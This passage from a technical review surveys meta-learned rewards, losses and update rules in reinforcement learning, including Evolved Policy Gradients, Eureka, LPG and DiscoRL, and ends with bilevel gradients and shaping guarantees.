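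"Evolved Policy Gradients" tested its evolved loss function on simulated robots whose bodies, surroundings or goals varied from one lifetime to the next. In four of the tasks, new agents using the loss learned without any reward, and did so faster than PPO agents that received it. The loss could replace the reward because evolution had already built into it the goal shared by all lifetimes of a task. The comparison slightly favors the loss, since PPO performs poorly when each update uses as few steps as in these experiments.

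In a harder test, Houthooft and colleagues evolved a loss for a four-legged robot whose goals were always on its right, then placed the goals on its left. New agents that learned from the evolved loss soon reached the goals. An RL² agent kept walking the wrong way, though more slowly, and MAML needed far more experience to adapt. Zheng and colleagues' reward also transferred better than policies did, which suggests that it is useful to keep a learned loss or reward separate from the policy.

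A loss can control how much the policy changes at each update, whereas a reward influences this only indirectly. The evolved loss produced mostly small updates but some sudden large ones, for example when a robot had been running in the wrong direction. However, this loss needs a policy's action probabilities as input, so it cannot train an ordinary Q-learner, which Zheng and colleagues' reward did.

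A loss evolved over lifetimes of 128 updates also made agents worse if they trained for longer than that. Houthooft and colleagues fixed this by starting some lifetimes from partly trained policies, and agents then kept learning for up to 1,536 updates.

In one task, the search used about 50 billion simulated steps (256 workers at about 196 million each) to make roughly 3,000 changes to the loss. That is about fifty times the experience used to learn the Key-Box reward, though the tasks are too different to compare efficiency directly.

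Houthooft and colleagues considered learning a reward alone to be trivial in many cases. An agent learning to walk, for example, may only need a reward for distance. This holds for tasks with an obvious measure of progress, but not for tasks like Empty Rooms.

### Training the reward without looking inside the learner

Pappalardo and colleagues trained an intrinsic reward without a meta-gradient by applying PPO to the reward network. During training, the network draws each reward from a normal distribution whose mean it computes. If a lifetime goes better than expected, PPO makes the rewards drawn earlier in that lifetime more likely.

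Their learner makes so many updates that it is convenient not to differentiate them. It collects 2,000 steps of experience, then makes 64 passes over them in 16 batches each, for a total of 1,024 gradient steps. It does this twice in a lifetime of 4,000 steps. A full meta-gradient would have to pass back through all 2,048 gradient steps, whereas this method needs only a record of what happened and which rewards the network gave.

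The tasks came from MetaWorld, a collection of problems for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a point, close a door or press a button, with 50 arrangements for training and another 50 for testing. The agent was not given the goal's location. The reward network received a small penalty at the end of a failed episode and a reward of 0.3 to 1 for success, with faster successes earning more. During training, the outer loop also used MetaWorld's hand-designed rewards.

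The learned reward beat the hand-designed one on all three tasks. Agents that learned only from the success signal made little or no progress. The learned reward worked as well in the test arrangements as in the training ones.

Learned rewards did not extend as well to new kinds of task. Pappalardo and colleagues trained another reward function on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window, and tested it on five others, such as pulling a lever. On those five, new agents still improved on their random starting policies, but they succeeded far less often than on the training tasks. The reward function seems to have captured much that was specific to the ten training tasks.

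They also used the same outer loop to train an *advantage function*, which rates how much better each action was than the policy's usual choice. An agent normally calculates this from rewards and value estimates. Learned advantages gave significantly better results than learned rewards on the button-pressing task and the ten training tasks, and about the same results elsewhere. So what the outer loop learns can matter even when the loop and the tasks stay the same. Learned rewards are still practical because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use them.

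### Programs for curiosity

The methods so far adjust numbers in a table or network that a person designed. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for the design itself in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*. They looked for a program that calculates an intrinsic reward at every step and, unlike Niekum's evolved programs, can adapt that reward to the agent's experience.

A program that computes a curiosity bonus combines several operations, such as predicting the next observation and measuring the error. A program either contains an operation or does not, so a derivative cannot measure the effect of adding or removing one. A search has to build different programs and train agents with them. Alet and colleagues saved computation by predicting from a program's structure how well it would do, trying the most promising programs first, and stopping a trial early if the agent's learning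 curve looked poor.

They expected programs to work in a wider range of environments than the weights of a trained network, and hoped that one result would serve very different tasks. This hope gave them a further reason to run a computationally heavy search, besides the argument of Bratman and colleagues that long use can justify one.

Other researchers used evolution to search for programs that serve as loss functions. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one search that started from scratch and rediscovered DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. When the researchers added DQN to the starting population, the search found versions that generalised better. Another search, MetaPG, scored its candidates separately on performance, generality and stability. Evolution can keep several candidates with different strengths, while a meta-gradient requires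 a single objective to maximise. These searches produced new learning algorithms rather than rewards, so their success provides little evidence about whether evolution is a good way to find rewards.

### Language models that rewrite reward code

Random changes to a program usually make it worse, so program searches that rely on them waste many trials. *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023) used a language model to make the changes instead. The model writes several reward functions as code, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each one. The model then uses feedback from the training to write improved versions. The resulting reward is intrinsic because a separate measure of task success determines which version is best.

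They tested this on two sets of simulated robot tasks, Isaac and Dexterity. The generated rewards did at least as well as rewards written by human experts on every Isaac task and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. When they replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, the generated rewards did worse but still matched or beat the human ones on most Isaac tasks.

Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but outperformed them. This is some evidence that the language model was not just reproducing standard solutions.

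The human rewards are a useful baseline, but beating them does not show that language models find better rewards than meta-gradients. The two methods also solved different problems. Ma and colleagues searched for a separate reward for each task, while Zheng and colleagues trained one reward function for a distribution of tasks.

Ma and colleagues compared their system with L2R, an earlier method in which a language model had access to some of the same reward components as the human experts. Their system was already ahead after its first round, when both methods had tried the same number of rewards. A large part of its advantage therefore came from being able to write arbitrary code, although the rewards continued to improve as the system rewrote them in later rounds.

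Systems from 2025 and 2026 keep the same basic loop but produce and test candidates differently. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the language model receives the code and results of the best reward so far and writes several variations of it. The whole search is one conversation, so earlier attempts serve as examples for later ones. Concentrating on the best candidate is simple, but the search can get stuck in local optima, a problem Dabney and Barto encountered with gradients.

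*EvoNav* (2026) uses a more varied population to design rewards for robot navigation. It starts from a simplified version of an existing navigation reward. A language model then fixes weaknesses in single candidates, combines the strengths of two, or writes new ones to keep the population diverse. In the first of three search stages, the model receives correlation scores for the candidates, and in the other two it receives several measures of the performance of trained agents. Each reward function takes only the current state as input, so it has no memory, unlike the recurrent reward networks.

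The same kind of search can produce rewards for tasks that have no extrinsic reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a network learns to tell an agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent learns to behave so that the network cannot tell the difference. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) searches for the function that turns the network's output into rewards. A language model combines pairs of existing functions, and the search keeps the functions whose agents end up behaving most like the expert, rather than those whose agents do best at a task.

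*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) builds on REvolve, an earlier system that evolved reward code in several separate populations, and uses the same method to evolve code for the whole policy update rule. The paper argues that gradients are no use for this search because the candidates are different programs, not different settings of one program. That argument applies equally to reward code, but not to the weights of a reward network.

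These systems address different problems, so ranking them on one scale makes little sense. Their use of evolutionary search may also be inefficient. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that asking a language model for many independent answers can often match an evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary run can take tens of thousands of calls to the model. With reward code, however, every candidate also requires training an agent, which may take far more computation than writing the code. A fair test would need to count training runs as well as tokens.

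### Comparing the methods

Goldie and colleagues compared several of these approaches directly, but not for intrinsic rewards. They studied a *drift function* (the part of PPO's loss that discourages large changes to the policy), a complete update rule called LPG, and several learned optimisers. They trained a network for each, using a meta-gradient for LPG and evolution strategies for the rest. They then tried to copy most of these networks into other networks or into short formulas (*distillation*). Separately, they asked a language model to propose code. The table gives their ratings.

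| Method | New experience needed | Training time | Ease of interpretation | Scaling to complex objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Copying it into a network of the same size | None | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Copying it into a formula | None | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Code from a language model | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

The language model did best with simple algorithm components. For a simple optimiser with only a few inputs, its proposals were clearly the best in both the training environments and new ones. Its proposed drift functions did worse than the trained network in the training environments but generalised best to new ones. They closely resembled the PPO function that the search started from, which already works on many tasks.

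The language model failed on an optimiser called OPEN, which has about 20 inputs. Many of its proposals caused errors, and it could not make good use of the extra inputs. In a version of OPEN with memory, its best proposal generalised better than the trained network but was almost the same as Adam, the standard optimiser it had started from. Goldie and colleagues left the language model out of the LPG test because there was no suitable known algorithm to start from. They also gave the proposals an advantage by tuning their settings, such as the learning rate, for each environment.

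If the same pattern holds for rewards, language models should do well when the reward depends on a few quantities with clear names, such as hunger and the state of two boxes. Trained networks would still be better for rewards that depend on a long history, as in Empty Rooms. This is only a guess from results about losses and optimisers. Reward functions have one advantage over optimisers as a task for language models, because people can usually describe in words what an agent should achieve, but few could describe what an optimiser should do with 20 inputs.

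Goldie and colleagues did not train any object with both evolution and meta-gradients, so their study does not show which is better at training the networks themselves. They cite 2024 work by Jackson and colleagues in which evolution often found better learning algorithms than meta-gradients did.

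## From learned rewards to learned update rules, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, most of the team that had trained a reward function on the lifetime return went on to train an entire *update rule*, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes to its policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used a meta-gradient to train this rule. The agents again learned from the extrinsic reward, and the outer loop changed how they learned from it.

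### The learned policy gradient

Most policy gradient agents also learn a value function, which predicts future reward. Researchers chose by hand both this prediction and the formula that uses it to update the policy. In the *learned policy gradient* (LPG), the outer loop determines both.

For each state, an LPG agent outputs its policy and a vector y of 30 numbers that add up to 1. At first these numbers mean nothing. Every 20 steps, a second network, with parameters η, goes through the agent's latest experience from the last step back to the first. For each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, a marker for the end of an episode, the probability that the agent gave to its chosen action, and the vectors y for the current and next states. It outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, and the agent's parameters θ move in the direction

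π̂ ∇ log π(a | s; θ) − α_y ∇ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

averaged over the batch. In the first term, π̂ takes the place of the return in an ordinary policy gradient. The second term moves y towards ŷ. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and α_y sets the weight of this term.

Some training episodes lasted 2,000 steps, so 20 steps of experience may give no sign of later rewards. Ordinary agents use the value of the last state to estimate those rewards. LPG has to learn a similar estimate, which is hard because y has no effect on behaviour until the second network learns to use it in calculating π̂.

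The outer loop maximises the return of the agent's final policy, not the return over its whole lifetime. The meta-gradient passes through only five updates, as it does for the reward function of Zheng and colleagues. Oh and colleagues ran 960 lifetimes at a time for about 10 billion steps in total, roughly ten times the experience used to learn the Key-Box reward. Training took about 24 hours on 16 cores of TPU-v2, a Google chip for machine learning.

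Training was unstable, partly because the environments differed so much. If the agent's learning rate is too high in one environment and too low in another, π̂ needs to be smaller in the first and larger in the second. Oh and colleagues therefore used a separate search to choose the learning rate and α_y for each environment. They also penalised large outputs and overconfident predictions in the outer objective. Training tended to become very unstable when they removed any one of these measures.

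*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, also from 2020, introduced FRODO, an algorithm that adjusts the objective while a single agent learns, much as LIRPG adjusts the reward. LPG instead produces a finished rule for new agents to use.

### What LPG learned from toy worlds

The training set had fifteen small environments: ten grid worlds and five "delayed chains", in which the agent's first action determines a reward of 1 or −1 at the end of the episode. LPG outperformed A2C on most of the fifteen, although the outer loop used A2C to calculate the meta-gradient.

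Oh and colleagues also trained a version of LPG that was given an ordinary value function and learned only how to update the policy. It did much worse than the full LPG and no better overall than A2C, so most of the gain came from learning what to predict.

To find out what y represented, they trained a small network to predict the true values of states from it. The predicted values were almost as accurate as those of a standard value-learning method with the same discount factor. The vector also contained good estimates for lower discount factors, which a single value cannot provide. Two agents with different random starting vectors ended up with nearly the same predictions, so the rule had given y a stable meaning, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

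Oh and colleagues then used the rule to train agents on 57 Atari games. The agents scored above human level on 14 games and beat A2C on a few, but A2C was better overall. The rule transferred surprisingly well, given that it was trained mostly on tables of states. It helped that the researchers picked the best rule and settings by testing on Breakout and Boxing and then added a learned baseline to the policy update. Performance on Atari improved as they added training environments, especially the delayed chains, which suggested that a larger and more varied set might produce a better rule.

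### DiscoRL

The project page *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies an article in *Nature*, describes a much larger attempt. DiscoRL also trains a network that converts rewards and predictions into updates. Some of the agent's predictions now have a fixed meaning, such as the value of an action, while others get their meaning from training.

The researchers trained the first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. For the second, Disco103, they added the 16 games of ProcGen, which have randomly generated levels, and 30 tasks from DMLab, a set of three-dimensional worlds. They tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab without training the rule further, and tested both rules on three games that neither had been trained on: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and improved with more training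 experience and with more numerous, varied and complex environments. The predictions without a fixed meaning anticipated large rewards and changes in how random the policy would be.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a much smaller experiment that applies DiscoRL's training method to randomly generated games, reports how much data and compute DiscoRL used. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total, 3.4 times as many as LPG. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, which is 320 times as many core-hours as LPG, on a newer generation of chip. Much of the increase is probably because DiscoRL's agents had to process images with large networks, whereas most of LPG's agents were small tables.

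DiscoRL made these meta-gradients practical to compute by combining the memory-saving method of Kemaev and colleagues with checkpointing, lower numerical precision and a scheme for moving parameters out of the chips' memory.

### Independent tests of Disco103

Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN on six tasks. The table also includes a rule he trained from scratch and the same rule before training. Each score is the average return of five agents after 4 million steps.

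| Task | Disco103 | DQN | Gaspard's rule | Untrained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 | −227 | −499 |
| Lunar Lander | 94 | 188 | 47 | −185 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 | 178 | 150 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 409 | 282 | 161 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 | 189 | 75 |

DQN did better on four tasks and Disco103 on two, although the difference on Seaquest is small compared with the spread between agents. This test doesn't contradict the published results, because Gaspard's agents had small networks and read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, while DiscoRL's Atari tests lasted up to 200 million steps. But it suggests that Disco103 doesn't improve on older algorithms at every scale.

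Gaspard trained his own rule on sixteen artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Training took 225 million steps and about 616 GPU hours. The trained rule beat the untrained one on all 26 test games but fell short of DQN on most of them. In this single training run, a modest amount of compute produced a rule that worked but was not yet competitive.

The update rule Disco103 has a recurrent state that persists from one update to the next throughout an agent's lifetime, and this memory helps it cope with very small rewards. Luo (2026) examined the memory in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, using Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball. Agents did well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, but when he reset the state to zero after each update, they did well only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

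Luo also reversed the agents' actions partway through training. DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103 when their *replay buffers*, which store past experience, had equal capacity. Disco103 had at first seemed to recover much better, but that advantage came from the difference in buffers and not from the learned rule, because much of the experience in DQN's buffer was misleading after the reversal.

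### Why a reward function may not scale as well

DiscoRL shows that meta-gradients can train a large network using image-based agents in complex games, so the computation needed to differentiate through an agent's updates is not a fundamental barrier to learning rewards on that scale. But none of these experiments trained a reward function, and there are reasons to expect rewards to be harder to learn.

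LPG's network receives rewards, probabilities and predictions, which have the same form in every environment. It never receives the agent's observations, so it cannot learn what a key looks like, and most of what it learns has to be general. A reward function for Key-Box, by contrast, has to recognise the key. If researchers trained such a function on 57 Atari games, it could learn a separate set of useful objects for each game, which might not help in a new one.

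A learned reward can also take much longer to help than a learned update rule. A better update rule can improve the policy within a few updates, which a truncated meta-gradient can detect, but a reward for exploration may lower the return for a long time before it helps. The lifetime value function can account for this delayed benefit in small worlds, but it has to predict how an agent will keep learning, which is probably much harder in a complex game.

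Disco103 shows no clear advantage in exploration. Luo tested it on DeepSea, in which an agent has to make a sequence of correct moves to find the reward. At a depth of 12 moves, Disco103 solved the task in 12 of 15 runs, while A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. None of the three solved deeper versions reliably.

In a separate test at the same depth, with 12,000 episodes per run, Disco103 found the reward at least once in 11 of 15 runs, and A2C did so in all 15. In the standard version of DeepSea, an agent that chooses randomly between two moves finds the reward on average once in 2¹² = 4,096 episodes, so it would succeed at least once in about 95 per cent of runs of this length. On this evidence, Disco103 does not search more effectively than chance. By contrast, one of the main effects of learned rewards in Empty Rooms was to encourage systematic search.

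DiscoRL combined many lifetimes, image-based agents and meta-gradients to train an update rule. The lifetime-trained reward of Zheng and colleagues, the robot-arm reward of Pappalardo and colleagues, and LIRPG each lacked at least one of these three elements. A comparable test for rewards would keep the update rule fixed, train one reward function on the same games, and give it to new agents in games it had not been trained on.

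### Learning how far to trust a bonus

Designers often have a bonus in mind but don't know whether it will help. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let a meta-gradient decide how much weight to give it. Their agent learns from

r(s, a) + z(s, a; η) f(s, a)

where r is the extrinsic reward, f is the designer's bonus and z is a learned weight. A weight of zero ignores the bonus, and a negative weight reverses it. The outer loop adjusts η to increase the extrinsic return alone.

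The two-action example used earlier for LIRPG shows how this works. The extrinsic reward is 1 for a1 and 0 for a2. Suppose the designer mistakenly adds a bonus of −1 for a1 and +1 for a2, with a single weight z for both. The agent's rewards are then 1 − z and z, and one update from θ = 0 gives

θ′ = 0.25[(1 − z) − z] = 0.25(1 − 2z)

With full trust in the bonus (z = 1), θ′ is −0.25 and the probability of the better action falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. Without the bonus it rises to 0.56, and with z = −1 it rises to 0.68. The derivative of θ′ with respect to z is −0.5, so the meta-gradient is negative for every z and keeps lowering it. Once z is negative, the update reverses the bonus's advice, which is as informative as correct advice because it is always wrong.

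In experiments on balancing a pole and on MuJoCo robots, the method used helpful bonuses and learned to ignore or reverse unhelpful ones. This problem is easier than learning a reward from nothing, since the designer has already supplied f. But the method can only reweight f, so it cannot create a reward where f is zero.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, also blended the designer's primary reward with auxiliary rewards that might be misleading, and judged the blend by the primary reward alone. They found that the learned reward could compensate for flaws in the agent's learning algorithm as well as for badly chosen auxiliary rewards, which fits Sorg's account of limited agents.

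### Gradients for an agent that has finished learning

Gupta and colleagues did not differentiate through each update. They used *implicit differentiation*, which assumes that the agent has learned all it can from its current reward. At that point, small changes to θ no longer raise the agent's return J_in, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero. If the reward parameters η change slightly, the best θ has to move so that this gradient stays at zero. That condition gives

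dθ∗/dη = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇_θ J_in)/∂η

where θ∗ is the best θ for the current reward and H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of J_in with respect to θ. The formula depends only on where learning ends, so a program can discard the record of the earlier updates. But for a policy with 100,000 parameters, H has 10 billion entries and would take up 40 gigabytes. Programs therefore usually approximate its effect without storing the matrix.

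This is a form of *bilevel optimisation*, in which the solution of one optimisation problem is part of another. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, avoid the Hessian altogether. ("Hypergradient" is another name for the gradient of the outer objective.) They give the agent a bonus for keeping its policy random, with a weight τ. The best policy then has a known form: the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Differentiating this formula gives

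∇_η log π(a | s) = [W(s, a) − U(s)] / τ

W(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of the reward's derivatives with respect to the reward parameters after the agent takes action a in state s. U(s) is the average of W(s, a) over actions drawn from the policy. Raising a reward parameter therefore makes an action more likely if the action leads to more of the reward controlled by that parameter than the policy's average action does. The agent can learn W much as it learns Q-values, using the derivative of the reward in place of the reward.

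Saxena and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to reduce the error to ε grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier method. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples instead of eight. These rates don't determine how many samples a particular problem needs.

The proof drops two earlier assumptions. The 1/ε³ result required the outer objective to satisfy the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*, which implies that the slope is zero only at a best solution and so rules out the local optima that Dabney and Barto encountered. An earlier method based on the Hessian required the agent's problem to have a single solution. The new result instead assumes that the agent's policy can come close to the ideal exponential form, and that the two respond to changes in the reward in nearly the same way. If the policy network is too limited for this, an error remains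 in the gradient however many samples the method collects.

These assumptions make the theory a poor fit for the agents that gain most from intrinsic rewards, such as Sorg's short-lived fishing agents. Implicit differentiation does not account for how long learning takes, so a reward that only speeds up learning gets no credit.

The theory is more useful when nobody can write down the right reward. In the main example of Saxena and colleagues, the outer objective measures how well the reward function explains people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The reward must therefore represent what people want, and even an agent with no limitations would need it.

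### Learning a reward from data

Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, apply bilevel optimisation to generative models, which learn to produce outputs resembling a set of examples. Such models are usually trained by maximising the probability they assign to the examples. They instead train the model on a reward with a policy gradient, and the outer loop adjusts the reward so that the trained model assigns the examples the highest probability. This probability serves as the extrinsic return.

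In a simple case, the best reward has an exact formula. Suppose the examples y vary around a known mean with variance σ², and the model's outputs ŷ have the same mean but variance b. The reward is −u(ŷ − y)², plus a bonus for randomness with weight λ. Increasing b costs the model u·b in reward and earns it (λ/2) log b in bonus, so the model settles at b = λ/(2u). The examples are most probable when b = σ², and the best reward therefore has

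u = λ/(2σ²)

When the examples are noisier, the reward should penalise the model less for missing one. The formula also contains λ, a setting of the learner, so even here the best reward depends on how the learner works as well as on the task.

With many dimensions, the best reward function may not be unique. If the model has to use the same variance in every direction, a range of reward functions leads to the same result, so someone who inspected one of them could mistake an arbitrary choice for something the data required. On artificial data, a neural network trained with the best reward matched the standard method's final fit and learned the correct mean and variance sooner. Benechehab and colleagues also apply their approach to classifying tables of data and to learning models of an environment. These applications go well beyond grid worlds, but they use the learned reward to fit data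 rather than to help an agent explore or earn more extrinsic reward.

### What a learned reward does to the best policy

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a learned reward may change it. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 when the agent leaves a building, and a learned reward adds 0.02 for each step spent searching it. With a discount factor of 0.99, searching forever gives a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, so an agent that maximises the total never leaves. If training lifetimes are too short for agents to discover this, the outer loop gets no signal to lower the bonus. Keeping the extrinsic reward in the total, as LIRPG does, does not by itself prevent this.

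The method of Hu and colleagues can also lose the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy, even when the designer's bonus f is based on a potential and is safe on its own. Multiplying f by the same constant everywhere only rescales the potential. But if the weight z differs between states, the bonuses no longer cancel out over a lifetime, and the agent may collect them by cycling through the same states. Restricting the outer loop to learning a potential would restore the guarantee for a fixed reward, but would rule out the lasting incentives that help limited agents most. Gupta and colleagues found many settings in which potential-based shaping made performance significantly worse, so preserving the best policy doesn't ensure that an agent will find it.

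Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, classifies twelve families of methods, one of which is bilevel and meta-learned rewards, by how their rewards change over time, what information drives the changes and which theoretical guarantees apply. It also separates methods that add to the task reward from those that replace it. LIRPG normally adds to the task reward, while the lifetime-trained reward of Zheng and colleagues replaces it, so the agent's goal depends entirely on the outer loop having found a good reward.

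Bahrpeyma points out that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that stays fixed, whereas many modern methods revise the reward during training. A changing potential can still be safe if the program records its value at each visit. The bonus at step t is then γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ), and the sum over a lifetime still comes to −Φ₀(s₀). If the program instead uses the current potential for both states, the sum becomes

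−Φ₀(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ [Φₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)]

The extra terms depend on which states the agent visits when their potentials change, so they can favour one policy over another. Replay buffers cause a related problem because they mix bonuses from different times unless the program recalculates the old ones.

Even a reward that preserves the best policy can change too quickly for the agent to learn from it. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of change and the stability of learning as unresolved. Xu and colleagues had to give their agents the current discount factor as an input so that they could cope with changes in it. The discount factor is a single number, while a reward network has many parameters, so giving the agent the equivalent information would be much harder.
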